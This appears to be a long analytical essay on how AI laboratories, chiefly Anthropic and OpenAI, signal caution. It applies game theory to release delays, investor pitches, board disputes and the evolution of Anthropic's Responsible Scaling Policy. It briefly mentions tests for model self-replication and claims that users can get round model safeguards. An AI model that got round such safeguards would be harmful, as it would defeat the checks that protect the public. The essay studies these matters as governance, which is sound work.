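A calculation with invented numbers illustrates what had changed since GPT-2. Suppose a laboratory that keeps its weights private gains s from sales, p from publicity and h, the value it places on the harm avoided, but loses g in goodwill among researchers. It keeps the weights private if h + s + p > g. Let g be 30 for every laboratory, and h be 60 for a careful laboratory and 10 for a less careful one.

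With no sales or publicity, the careful laboratory keeps its weights private because it gains 60 from doing so, more than the penalty g of 30 that researchers impose on closed models. The less careful laboratory would gain only 10, so it publishes, and outsiders can tell the two apart. If withholding also brings publicity worth 25, the less careful laboratory gains 35 and withholds as well, which is what sceptics suspected in 2019. If there is no publicity but an interface earns 100, the less careful laboratory gains 110 and the careful one 160, so both sell access. The choice would then distinguish them only if researchers punished closed models severely, with g between 110 and 160.

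Outsiders would have learned more from decisions in which safety and revenue conflicted, such as how many paying customers to turn away or how long to keep a profitable use off the interface. The Microsoft licence is a partial example. OpenAI would have kept sole control of GPT-3 by supplying it only through its own interface, but the licence gave Microsoft rights to the model too. That decision is easier to explain by a desire for revenue than by concern about misuse, although Microsoft was already running the servers.

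## Caution in public and ambition in the pitch deck, 2021 to 2023

Several of the people who built GPT-3 left OpenAI within months of the model going on sale. Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research, his sister Daniela and some of their colleagues left over what they called "directional differences" and founded Anthropic in 2021. VentureBeat recalled in 2023 that Dario Amodei had introduced it as focused mainly on AI safety research, though he already saw many ways for the work to make money. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also funds research into the dangers of AI, led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. At least some of Anthropic's earliest backers therefore wanted a laboratory that was cautious as well as profitable.

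### A chatbot kept for research

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. *Core views on AI safety*, a long statement of strategy dated 8 March 2023, explains the choice. By then the company had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. It opened access to businesses on 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4.

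Read literally, the statement that the gap had narrowed means that Claude was still ahead of anything the public could use when Anthropic began to deploy it, and at least one critic read it that way at the time.

It is hard to say how much the delay hurt Anthropic. In the spring of 2022 no company had shown that large numbers of people would pay for a chatbot, and Anthropic had enough money from investors to do without sales for a while. But Anthropic did not explain its decision until *Core views*, almost a year later, whereas OpenAI had announced GPT-2 and the decision to withhold it together. If Anthropic had mainly wanted publicity from withholding the model, it would probably have mentioned it sooner.

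### What ChatGPT did to the cost of waiting

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it gained a million users in five days. Anthropic was now giving up large sales by delaying its own release, and each further month of delay prevented less harm because the public already had a capable chatbot.

In the earlier example of a delayed release, a month of waiting cost a laboratory its lost revenue minus the value it placed on the harm prevented. That value was 60 (in millions of dollars) for a careful laboratory and 10 for a less careful one. If a chatbot would have earned only 20 a month before ChatGPT, waiting would have cost the less careful laboratory a net 10 a month, while the careful one would have been better off by 40 and would have waited even with nobody watching. If revenue then rises to 100 and the harm prevented falls to a sixth of what it was, a month of waiting costs the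 careful laboratory 90 and the less careful one about 98, so both release.

On these invented numbers, outsiders could learn very little about Anthropic's character from its release of Claude in March 2023, because careful and less careful laboratories would both have released it then. They could learn a little more from the delay in 2022, but a less careful laboratory would have lost only 10 a month by copying it, a small loss in return for a reputation for caution.

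Google had also been slow to release its chatbots to the public, but ChatGPT led it to move faster. Its managers declared a "code red" in December, and the company set up a "green lane" to speed products through its internal safety and ethics reviews. Mollman reported in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger* (2023) that Google was also investing in Anthropic, a competitor, and Fortune (2023) later put the resulting stake at an estimated 10%.

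Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. In a promotional demonstration, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. The press noticed the error, and on 8 February shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by more than 7%. The fall wiped out about $100 billion of market value, over 300 times what Google had just invested in Anthropic.

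Investors seemed to have punished Google for rushing, which could reassure a careful laboratory, but they may equally have punished it for being behind. Microsoft had demonstrated a version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology the day before, and a mistake in Google's reply made Google look like the slower competitor. Google evidently did not conclude that it should slow down, because it opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain six weeks later.

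### *Core views* and the investor presentation

Anthropic published *Core views* during this scramble. *Core views* warned that rapid progress might set off races that would lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems. Anthropic said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating the capabilities of the most advanced models. It also planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if safety standards could be met, and to let an outside organisation evaluate its models. That September, it wrote the first of these commitments into its Responsible Scaling Policy.

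Anthropic was open about wanting powerful models. It argued that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability and that some safety methods work only on large models, so cautious researchers who fell far behind would be studying the wrong systems. But safety research could also speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, a trade-off Anthropic called "a balancing act".

In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the statement, Matuschak complained that the statement did not discuss anyone's incentives. He argued that founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to accelerate, and that any claim that they would resist those incentives needed a much longer defence.

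A month after *Core views*, TechCrunch obtained a presentation that Anthropic had prepared for investors. According to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), Anthropic wanted up to $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. It planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model it called "Claude-Next", ten times as powerful as any then available. Training would need about 10^25 calculations, which on AIwire's figures would take the world's fastest supercomputer at the time about 105 days at peak speed.

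Anthropic told investors that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that it believed the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

The two documents do not flatly contradict each other, since a company can decline to publish its methods, wait before releasing a model and still intend to train the best one. *Core views* had already told readers that Anthropic needed frontier models. But the reason it gave the public was that its research would be relevant only if it stayed near the frontier, while in the presentation it expected whoever led in 2025 or 2026 to have won. That belief gives a company a strong reason to race, and Anthropic had told the public a month earlier that it feared races.

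Some defenders read "anyone" as meaning new entrants, so that Anthropic could plan to outpace small startups while keeping level with OpenAI. Critics found this reading strained, since Anthropic was using the deck to raise money to compete with OpenAI, and the ordinary meaning of the word supports the critics. The deck is also imperfect evidence of Anthropic's plans, because startups routinely tell investors that they will win.

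### One speaker with two audiences

A laboratory that seeks both capital and safety researchers faces listeners who want to hear different things. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons 1989) models what a speaker in this position can credibly say. The speaker knows which of two states of the world is true and makes a cheap-talk claim about it. Each of two listeners then chooses between two actions, and her best choice depends on the true state. The speaker's payoff is the sum of what he gets from each listener.

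Let v₁ be what the speaker gains by being honest with the first listener, compared with lying to her, when the first state is true, and v₂ the same gain when the second state is true. Let w₁ and w₂ be the corresponding gains with the second listener. Speaking privately to the first listener, he is credible only if neither v₁ nor v₂ is negative, because otherwise he would lie in one of the two states. The same goes for w₁ and w₂ with the second listener. When he addresses both at once, only the totals count, and he is credible if

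v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0.

He can therefore be honest in public even if he would lie to each listener alone.

Suppose a laboratory is either ambitious, meaning it intends to push the frontier, or restrained, meaning it intends to stay a little behind. Investors pay more for ambition, and safety-minded recruits prefer restraint. Both kinds of laboratory want to impress both groups, but an ambitious one needs capital more and a restrained one needs researchers more. The payoffs below are invented.

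| Laboratory | Tells everyone it will push the frontier | Tells everyone it will hold back | Tells each audience privately what it wants to hear, and both believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Restrained | 30 | 50 | 80 |

In public, each laboratory gets 50 from telling the truth and 30 from lying, so both tell the truth and listeners can believe them. Here v₁ and w₂ are 50 and w₁ and v₂ are −30, so v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ both equal 20. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Neither audience alone would get an honest answer, but in public the laboratory's temptations to lie offset each other.

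Private meetings remove the discipline. Either kind of laboratory would claim ambition to an investor and restraint to a recruit. Sensible listeners know this and ignore both claims. If some listeners believe them, the laboratory collects up to 80.

Farrell and Gibbons compare public talk with private talk, but a real company uses both at once. A laboratory that can pitch investors in a private presentation doesn't need its public statement to persuade them, so it can write that statement for everyone else. Anthropic's two documents fit this pattern, whether or not anyone there planned it.

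Investors' enthusiasm plausibly became worth more to both kinds of laboratory after ChatGPT. If its value rises by 30, a restrained laboratory gets 60 by claiming ambition in public and 50 by telling the truth. Both kinds then claim ambition, and even public statements no longer help investors tell them apart.

Sometimes adding an audience makes a speaker less honest instead. Suppose a laboratory and its recruits talk honestly in private because both want a good match, and a researcher who hates racing would be unhappy at an ambitious laboratory. If the laboratory must answer the same questions with investors in the room, a restrained one may exaggerate its ambition, and the recruits learn nothing from its answers. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. Their example is a firm that would be honest with the capital market alone but wants to scare off a rival who is also listening. A laboratory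 that tells investors nobody will catch the leaders has a similar motive when rivals can hear. Anthropic's investors included a rival, since Google owned a share of the company and competed with it.

A laboratory may also prefer to be vague. If outsiders think the two kinds of laboratory are equally likely, investors afraid of missing the winner may still put money in, and recruits afraid of missing a careful employer may still apply. Either kind then gets 80 by revealing nothing, compared with 50 for telling the truth publicly and being believed. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who has two candidates for one promotion and wants both to stay, and so avoids saying which will get it.

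Later research supports the general idea but complicates the details. In the 1989 model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener alone is always honest with both together. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, added a third type of speaker and found cases where private communication can be informative but no public communication is credible. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found clear evidence in a laboratory experiment that adding a second audience changes communication between the speaker and the first.

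The model also leaves out reputation and leaks. Anthropic's presentation reached the public within weeks, and a company that expects a leak has reason to tell investors only what it could defend to its recruits. The leak did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. In September 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, whose most recent public valuation was nearly $5 billion.

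### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, a family of three models, and said the largest, Opus, outperformed its rivals on most common benchmarks. Some people on forums used by many AI safety researchers were dismayed because they believed Anthropic had promised not to do this.

Their main evidence came from private conversations. One participant discussed Anthropic's plans with Dario Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. He came away believing that the company would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only its second-best models and wait for another company to raise the standard. Another person recalled an employee explaining that Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the pack but not leading it, to avoid speeding up the race. A later critic claimed that the company's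 leaders had repeatedly given early investors and staff the same impression. The releases of Claude 1 and Claude 2 had also looked consistent with such a policy.

Anthropic's defenders pointed to what the company had written. *Core views* contains no promise to stay behind the frontier. Its sentence about not wishing to advance capabilities explains why the company did not publish certain research, and being "thoughtful" about demonstrations leaves room for almost any release. One defender thought there had been a general sense that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier, but that its statements suggested something closer to staying on it.

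Some also argued that Claude 3 had not pushed the frontier much. Apart from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, Opus scored only slightly better than the original GPT-4, which was almost a year old. It did worse than a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. But this defence would not cover a later model with a clear lead.

The recollections are probably accurate about the impression people took away, since several people's accounts agree and the policy they describe would explain the 2022 delay. They are much weaker evidence of a promise. An executive may describe a present intention that a hopeful listener hears as a commitment, and in October 2022 the company gave up little by holding that intention. A recruit who had joined because of it would have had nothing to hold the company to. If Anthropic did have such a policy, it could drop it without changing any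 document. One participant asked the company to state plainly whether it meant to push the frontier.

### A paper about signals and the director who co-wrote it

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), the CSET brief that applied Quek's four kinds of cost to AI, came out five months before Claude 3. It examined how governments could judge the intentions of AI companies. Its case study of language models compared two attempts to show responsibility. OpenAI had published a "system card" with GPT-4, which described the model's risks and the tests it had undergone, and Anthropic had held back Claude in 2022.

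The system card, they wrote, had been well received by researchers interested in GPT-4's risks but had been less successful as a broader signal that OpenAI cared about safety. They blamed the release of ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had intended it as a low-key "research preview" and built it on a model that its customers already used widely, so it presumably saw no need for such detailed testing. ChatGPT's success created a sense of urgency at other companies, and Google's green lane was one result. By the time the system card appeared, critics had also attacked OpenAI over copyright, the working conditions of its data labellers, and how easily users could get round its safety controls.

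"Decoding Intentions" was more favorable to Anthropic. It argued that by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. The paper classed the lost revenue as an installment cost, which makes some sense because customers who started with ChatGPT might never switch. But like a sunk cost, the lost revenue did not commit Anthropic to holding back its next release.

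They also judged that Anthropic wanted to promote good norms in the industry, not to recoup its losses through a larger market share. The leaked presentation casts some doubt on that judgment but does not disprove it, since a company may delay one model out of concern for norms and then seek the largest possible share with the next. Still, a reader who knew only about the delay would have had too simple a picture.

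One of the three, Helen Toner, was CSET's director of strategy and sat on the board of the OpenAI non-profit, which could dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman met her to complain that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety work and praise its biggest rival. He then told colleagues, in an email seen by *The New York Times*, that he had reprimanded her and that the paper was dangerous to the company while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating its use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as an academic study of how hard it is for the public to read the intentions of countries and companies.

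Altman was right that a director's criticism of OpenAI carries more weight than an outsider's, because she risks her position by making it. But her praise is credible only if she is also free to criticise. If directors may only express approval in public, outsiders learn nothing from it, because they would hear the same from the board of a careless company. By reprimanding Toner, Altman protected OpenAI from one damaging signal but made the board's praise less credible.

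The dispute soon became part of a larger one. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. On a call with the executives hours later, OpenAI's chief strategy officer accused the directors of endangering the company. Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission to ensure that AI benefits all of humanity. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

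When Musk's lawsuit came to trial in 2026, former directors testified that they had dismissed Altman over a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. Another former director, Tasha McCauley, described Altman misleading the board. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* recounts one instance, in which he falsely told a fellow director that McCauley wanted to remove Toner after the paper came out. The paper was therefore at most one cause of the dismissal, and the directors' larger complaint was that they could not check what they were supposed to oversee.

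During the crisis the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Lopatto (2026), reporting from the trial, quoted Toner as calling this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Amodei turned down both the job and the merger. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, argues that no other signal of credibility would have required Amodei to give up more, since he refused the top job at the world's most valuable AI company. Amodei probably gave up less than this suggests, because OpenAI was close to losing most of its employees and the board making the offer was about to lose its authority. He already ran a well-funded laboratory, so an ambitious founder in his position with no particular interest in safety might well have refused too.

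## The written promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023, the same month that Amazon agreed to invest in the company. OpenAI's directors offered Dario Amodei the job of chief executive that November. The policy described the conditions under which Anthropic would stop training a model, and outsiders could quote it to the company. Previously, they had to judge how far Anthropic would hold back from conversations with its staff and its delay in releasing Claude.

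### How the first version worked

Anthropic (2023) borrowed its structure from the biosafety levels that the US government sets for handling dangerous germs. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, by the harm they could do, and attached safeguards to each level. The relevant harms were catastrophes that would not have happened without the model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously posed no such risk, like a chess program. Claude 2 and its competitors were at ASL-2.

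A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what search engines and textbooks already allowed, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing early abilities to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would ignore a model's safety training when judging this, because a thief could almost certainly remove that training for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train.

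Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them and hostile states could do so only at significant expense. Before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's staff, world-class experts had to spend many dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying and failing to get it to help cause a catastrophe. Because the security had to be in place before training, the promise also covered models that Anthropic never meant to sell.

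The testing schedule was supposed to catch a model before it became dangerous. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method, and at least every three months. It aimed for the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that point were 600 units, the tests would trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger them, but it would at its next test, at 396 units, which is still about a third below the danger point.

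If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could decide that the test had been too cautious, write a better one, amend the policy and resume training. If the danger was real, it would not resume until it had defined the next level and put that level's security in place. If the model had already reached that level, staff would restrict access to its weights and consider deleting them. Customers would still be able to use the models they already had.

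Anthropic did not yet know what ASL-4 should require, but it promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model. It compared the scheme to building an aeroplane while flying it.

### Who could notice a breach, and who could punish it

*Decoding Intentions*, a CSET brief published the following month, classifies a promise like this as "tying hands". Anthropic encouraged people to read it that way. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, the company called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

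The promise barely constrained Anthropic in 2023, since it had no model near ASL-3. Anthropic also said it would manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. That clause might have constrained it earlier, because it should have meant holding spare cash or signing fewer long contracts, but outsiders could not see whether Anthropic did so.

Outsiders had few ways to see a breach of Anthropic's policy. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, would report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees could elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic would publish test results after release, "where possible", and it put off creating an anonymous channel for staff complaints until AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The board could change the policy after consulting the trustees, and Anthropic reserved the right to loosen it substantially in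 an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI recklessly towards catastrophe.

Anthropic itself disclosed the lapses that came to light in the first year. According to its public log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026), it admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that it had not designed the tests in one subject to give the sixfold margin. It judged the risk minimal in each case. The admission is mildly reassuring, because a company that wanted only to look good might have kept quiet about a three-day delay. But Anthropic dealt with the late tests by lengthening the interval between tests to six months, and it dropped the sixfold margin.

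The penalty for breaking the promise was therefore damage to Anthropic's reputation, and staff increased the potential damage by describing the promise as firmer than its text. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast. When another critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher there, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. If these accounts are right, some of the people closest to the policy believed in it, and their belief made it more persuasive to recruits than its wording did.

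### The other laboratories' frameworks

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI would deploy only models rated medium or below after safeguards, and would develop further only those rated high or below. This was simpler than Anthropic's scheme and in one respect tougher, because it set a level of risk at which development had to stop, though OpenAI assigned the ratings itself.

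Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which defined "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The company planned regular tests to give early warning of these levels, and treated a halt as one possible response to a warning. It called the framework exploratory and aimed to put it into effect by early 2025.

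Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say which risks it would find intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds, which was in effect a promise to pause. However, each company chose its own thresholds, and the governments present took no power to enforce them.

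*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis from the research group GovAI, reports that eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted frameworks by early 2026. Anthropic had hoped for a "race to the top" in which rivals copied its safeguards and regulators then required them, and California, New York and the European Union did go on to require large developers to publish such frameworks. This success made the policy less useful as a signal. In 2023 a recruit could learn something from only one laboratory having a framework. Once twelve had one, publishing a framework no longer distinguished a laboratory, and anyone comparing them had to read the documents and find out whether the companies obeyed them.

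*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored sixteen companies against a rubric and counted only what they had disclosed, so it measured visible compliance. An RSP depends heavily on what happens inside the company, including the security of the model weights. The companies scored far lower on weight security than on public reporting.

Companies also fell short on publishing safety information, the part of their promises that anyone could check. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. The first card was short and gave little detail on safety. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a model card, saying it was not a frontier model. Critics noticed both lapses immediately, but neither company seems to have suffered much.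 If the penalty for missing a public, easily checked deadline is so light, it is hard to believe that the penalty for a hidden breach would be heavy.

### Exits for the case where a rival goes first

All three laboratories came to reserve the right to relax if others were less careful.

| Date | Laboratory | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Promises to pause if safeguards lag, except in an extreme emergency |
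| October 2024 | Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if a rival reaches a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Says its adoption of the framework may depend on what others do |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Drops the promise to define each level's tests one level ahead |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
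| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrows its security standard, then activates ASL-3 |
| 12 February 2026 | Anthropic | Raises $30 billion from investors |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Removes the general promise to pause |

OpenAI's clause attracted the most attention. Fortune (2025) reported criticism from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Critics also objected that OpenAI had made it optional to test whether a model could spread disinformation. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) attached conditions to the clause. The company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

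Anthropic had adopted much the same exit six months earlier, more quietly. Under version 2 of the RSP, if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, since it would then be adding little risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. This clause was in a footnote, as Williams and Freund note, and many readers missed it and took in only the summary at the front of the policy. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, that summary still described a "commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

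The other changes of 2024 and 2025 mostly loosened Anthropic's commitments. It replaced fixed tests with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from the thresholds. Signs of self-replication, which had triggered ASL-3 in the first version, now triggered only further study. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article published that month as the first ASL-3 model came out, drew attention to this pattern. But some revisions added duties, such as a 2024 threshold for models that could speed up AI research, which the first version had left for ASL-4.

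Anthropic also kept the central promise the first time it applied. The company could not determine whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the line on biological weapons, but it applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025, thinks the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without the policy. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) lists the departments that had to cooperate, from the engineers running the filters to the people handling customers whose legitimate requests were blocked. Habryka replied that someone could still get round any model's safeguards with about ten hours' work, though he admitted he had thought about it for only five hours. Even if he is right, the policy changed what Anthropic did, at a cost the company called reasonable.

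### What version 3.0 removed and what replaced it

The next levels would have been much harder to meet. The higher standards were never fully written, but most people took them to mean protecting the weights from theft by state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that within two years except to pause development, potentially for years, or to restrict the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities in that time. If the standards were unattainable, the promise to meet them or pause was in practice a promise to pause. Habryka says he had long told employees that such security was unattainable, and that they dismissed him.

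On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but said that ruling this out was getting harder. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped that threshold. It kept the threshold for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

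Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy kept the ASL-3 protections as a firm minimum but moved security against the strongest states into the industry recommendations, which the company said it could not follow unilaterally. It replaced the pause with four other measures.

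- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment and safeguards. Anthropic will grade itself on them, and says they "are not hard commitments".
- Risk Reports, every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models and explain why the benefits justify it. They also cover unreleased models that pose significantly greater risks than the public ones.
- Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the new research threshold, and Anthropic has cut information that matters for judging the risk. Reviewers may hold no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticism.
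- Promises about competitors keep a small part of the pause. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and its own are weaker.

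The promise to pause therefore still applies to a laboratory that is far ahead, or one whose competitors all turn out to be careful. It no longer applies in the situation Anthropic expected, with several laboratories close together and some careless. Anthropic also decides whether the conditions hold. Karnofsky concedes that it is very hard to know a competitor's safeguards, or even its capabilities, and rates both the benefits and the drawbacks of these promises as fairly low. The promises were an early, cautious form of the conditional offers to slow down that laboratories made later in 2026.

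The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its rivals are dangerous too, the board and the Trust must also approve. Under version 2, the company could have used the same argument with less formal approval. Going ahead on that basis would be hard to reconcile with the promise about extreme cases made in Seoul, although each signatory's freedom to choose its own thresholds leaves room for dispute.

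### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and denied that the company was making a U-turn. Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation in its announcement. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone. It also said that the US government had moved towards competition and growth, and that some of the higher safeguards needed government help.

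Karnofsky gives another reason, more relevant to signalling. Because Anthropic would have had to stop if it declared that a model had crossed a line, there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He felt that pressure, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. The same problem affects any promise when the party making it also decides whether its conditions have been met. The heavier the penalty, the less outsiders can trust a report that they have not been met. On this view, Anthropic gave up a commitment so that its reports would be more honest.

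He also argued that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look deluded while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit. The company began with nearly the opposite theory, that visible restraint attracts talent and sets a standard.

Few critics wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had said it would. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said that people who break promises should answer for them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to act on it, but argued that employees and supporters had made serious decisions based on the old promise, as they had with the supposed promise not to push the frontier. The academic Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Anthropic had used the commitments to recruit safety-minded people and to dismiss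 critics.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted part of this. He wrote that staff, including himself, had presented the early commitments as much more ironclad than they were, and that this "merits criticism". He thought the talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more to recruits, but that the RSP had played some role. His admission is strong evidence of how the promise worked, since he had nothing obvious to gain from it.

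Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to prefer it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, use the promise's exit clause and be tempted to understate the extra risk, or drop the promise and explain why. They judged the last option the most honest, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and pointed out that Anthropic would still largely be assessing itself.

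### The price of rewriting a promise

When a promise comes due, a laboratory can keep it, break it, rewrite it, or persuade itself that the condition has not been met. It will keep the promise only if every alternative would do it more harm. Anthropic could always rewrite its promise to pause, so the promise could never hold the company to a pause that would do it more harm than rewriting would.

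In the earlier example of a delayed release, the careful laboratory lost a net $40 million for each month of waiting, and its reputation for care was worth $200 million. If rewriting the promise destroyed the whole reputation, the laboratory would accept a pause of up to five months and rewrite the promise to avoid a longer one. A two-year pause would cost $960 million. If rewriting destroyed only a quarter of the reputation, the laboratory would pause for at most about five weeks. A less careful laboratory, which loses $90 million a month, would pause for at most about two months in the first case and a little over two weeks in the second. The written promise would still hold for short pauses in this example, but Karnofsky was expecting a long one.

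The laboratory also does better to rewrite its promise early. If it waits until a dangerous model is ready for release, everyone sees it abandon the promise in the very situation the promise was written for. Karnofsky gave this as a reason to act in February, saying that a last-minute change might send a much worse signal. Outsiders should therefore expect a company to drop a promise that is hard to keep some time before it is tested, which lets the company truthfully say that it has never broken one.

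The written promise was binding enough to make Anthropic carry out ASL-3, which took a large effort across many departments, but not enough to make it accept a pause of a year or more. Internal friction also slowed changes to the policy. Karnofsky began pushing for the new version in February 2025 and it took him a year, which he cites in reply to people who say that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes.

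Events after February 2026 suggest that dropping the promise did Anthropic relatively little harm. Mainstream coverage was unfriendly, with *The Wall Street Journal* reporting that Anthropic had dialled back its safety commitments. But investors had put in $30 billion twelve days before the change, while drafts were already circulating among staff. A promise that might have halted the company evidently did not deter them, either because they knew it would be dropped or because they had never taken it seriously. Nine months later, Anthropic held a record share sale. The removal of a promise to stop training may even have been good news for shareholders.

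This evidence is rough because much else happened at about the same time. In particular, Anthropic was in a public confrontation with the US Department of War, and even Mowshowitz credited it with standing by its principles there. Some of the goodwill it gained may have hidden what it lost over the RSP.

Anthropic later made some concessions. In April it stated more clearly that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but it did not promise to do so. Later that month it allowed the Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This was the more valuable concession because it gave a body other than management some power to start a check. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4, its fourth revision in less than five months.

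Anthropic lost the most credibility with the people who had taken the policy most seriously. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic should stop using the word "committed" and say "intending" instead, and Habryka made the same objection when an employee described the new Risk Reports as a commitment. These readers now trust Anthropic's later promises less, including its promise to wait if it is far in the lead. Breaking that promise would also do less further damage to their trust, because they already half expect it. Mowshowitz left Anthropic one way to win them back, which was to pause for a long time at real expense, and he promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if it did.

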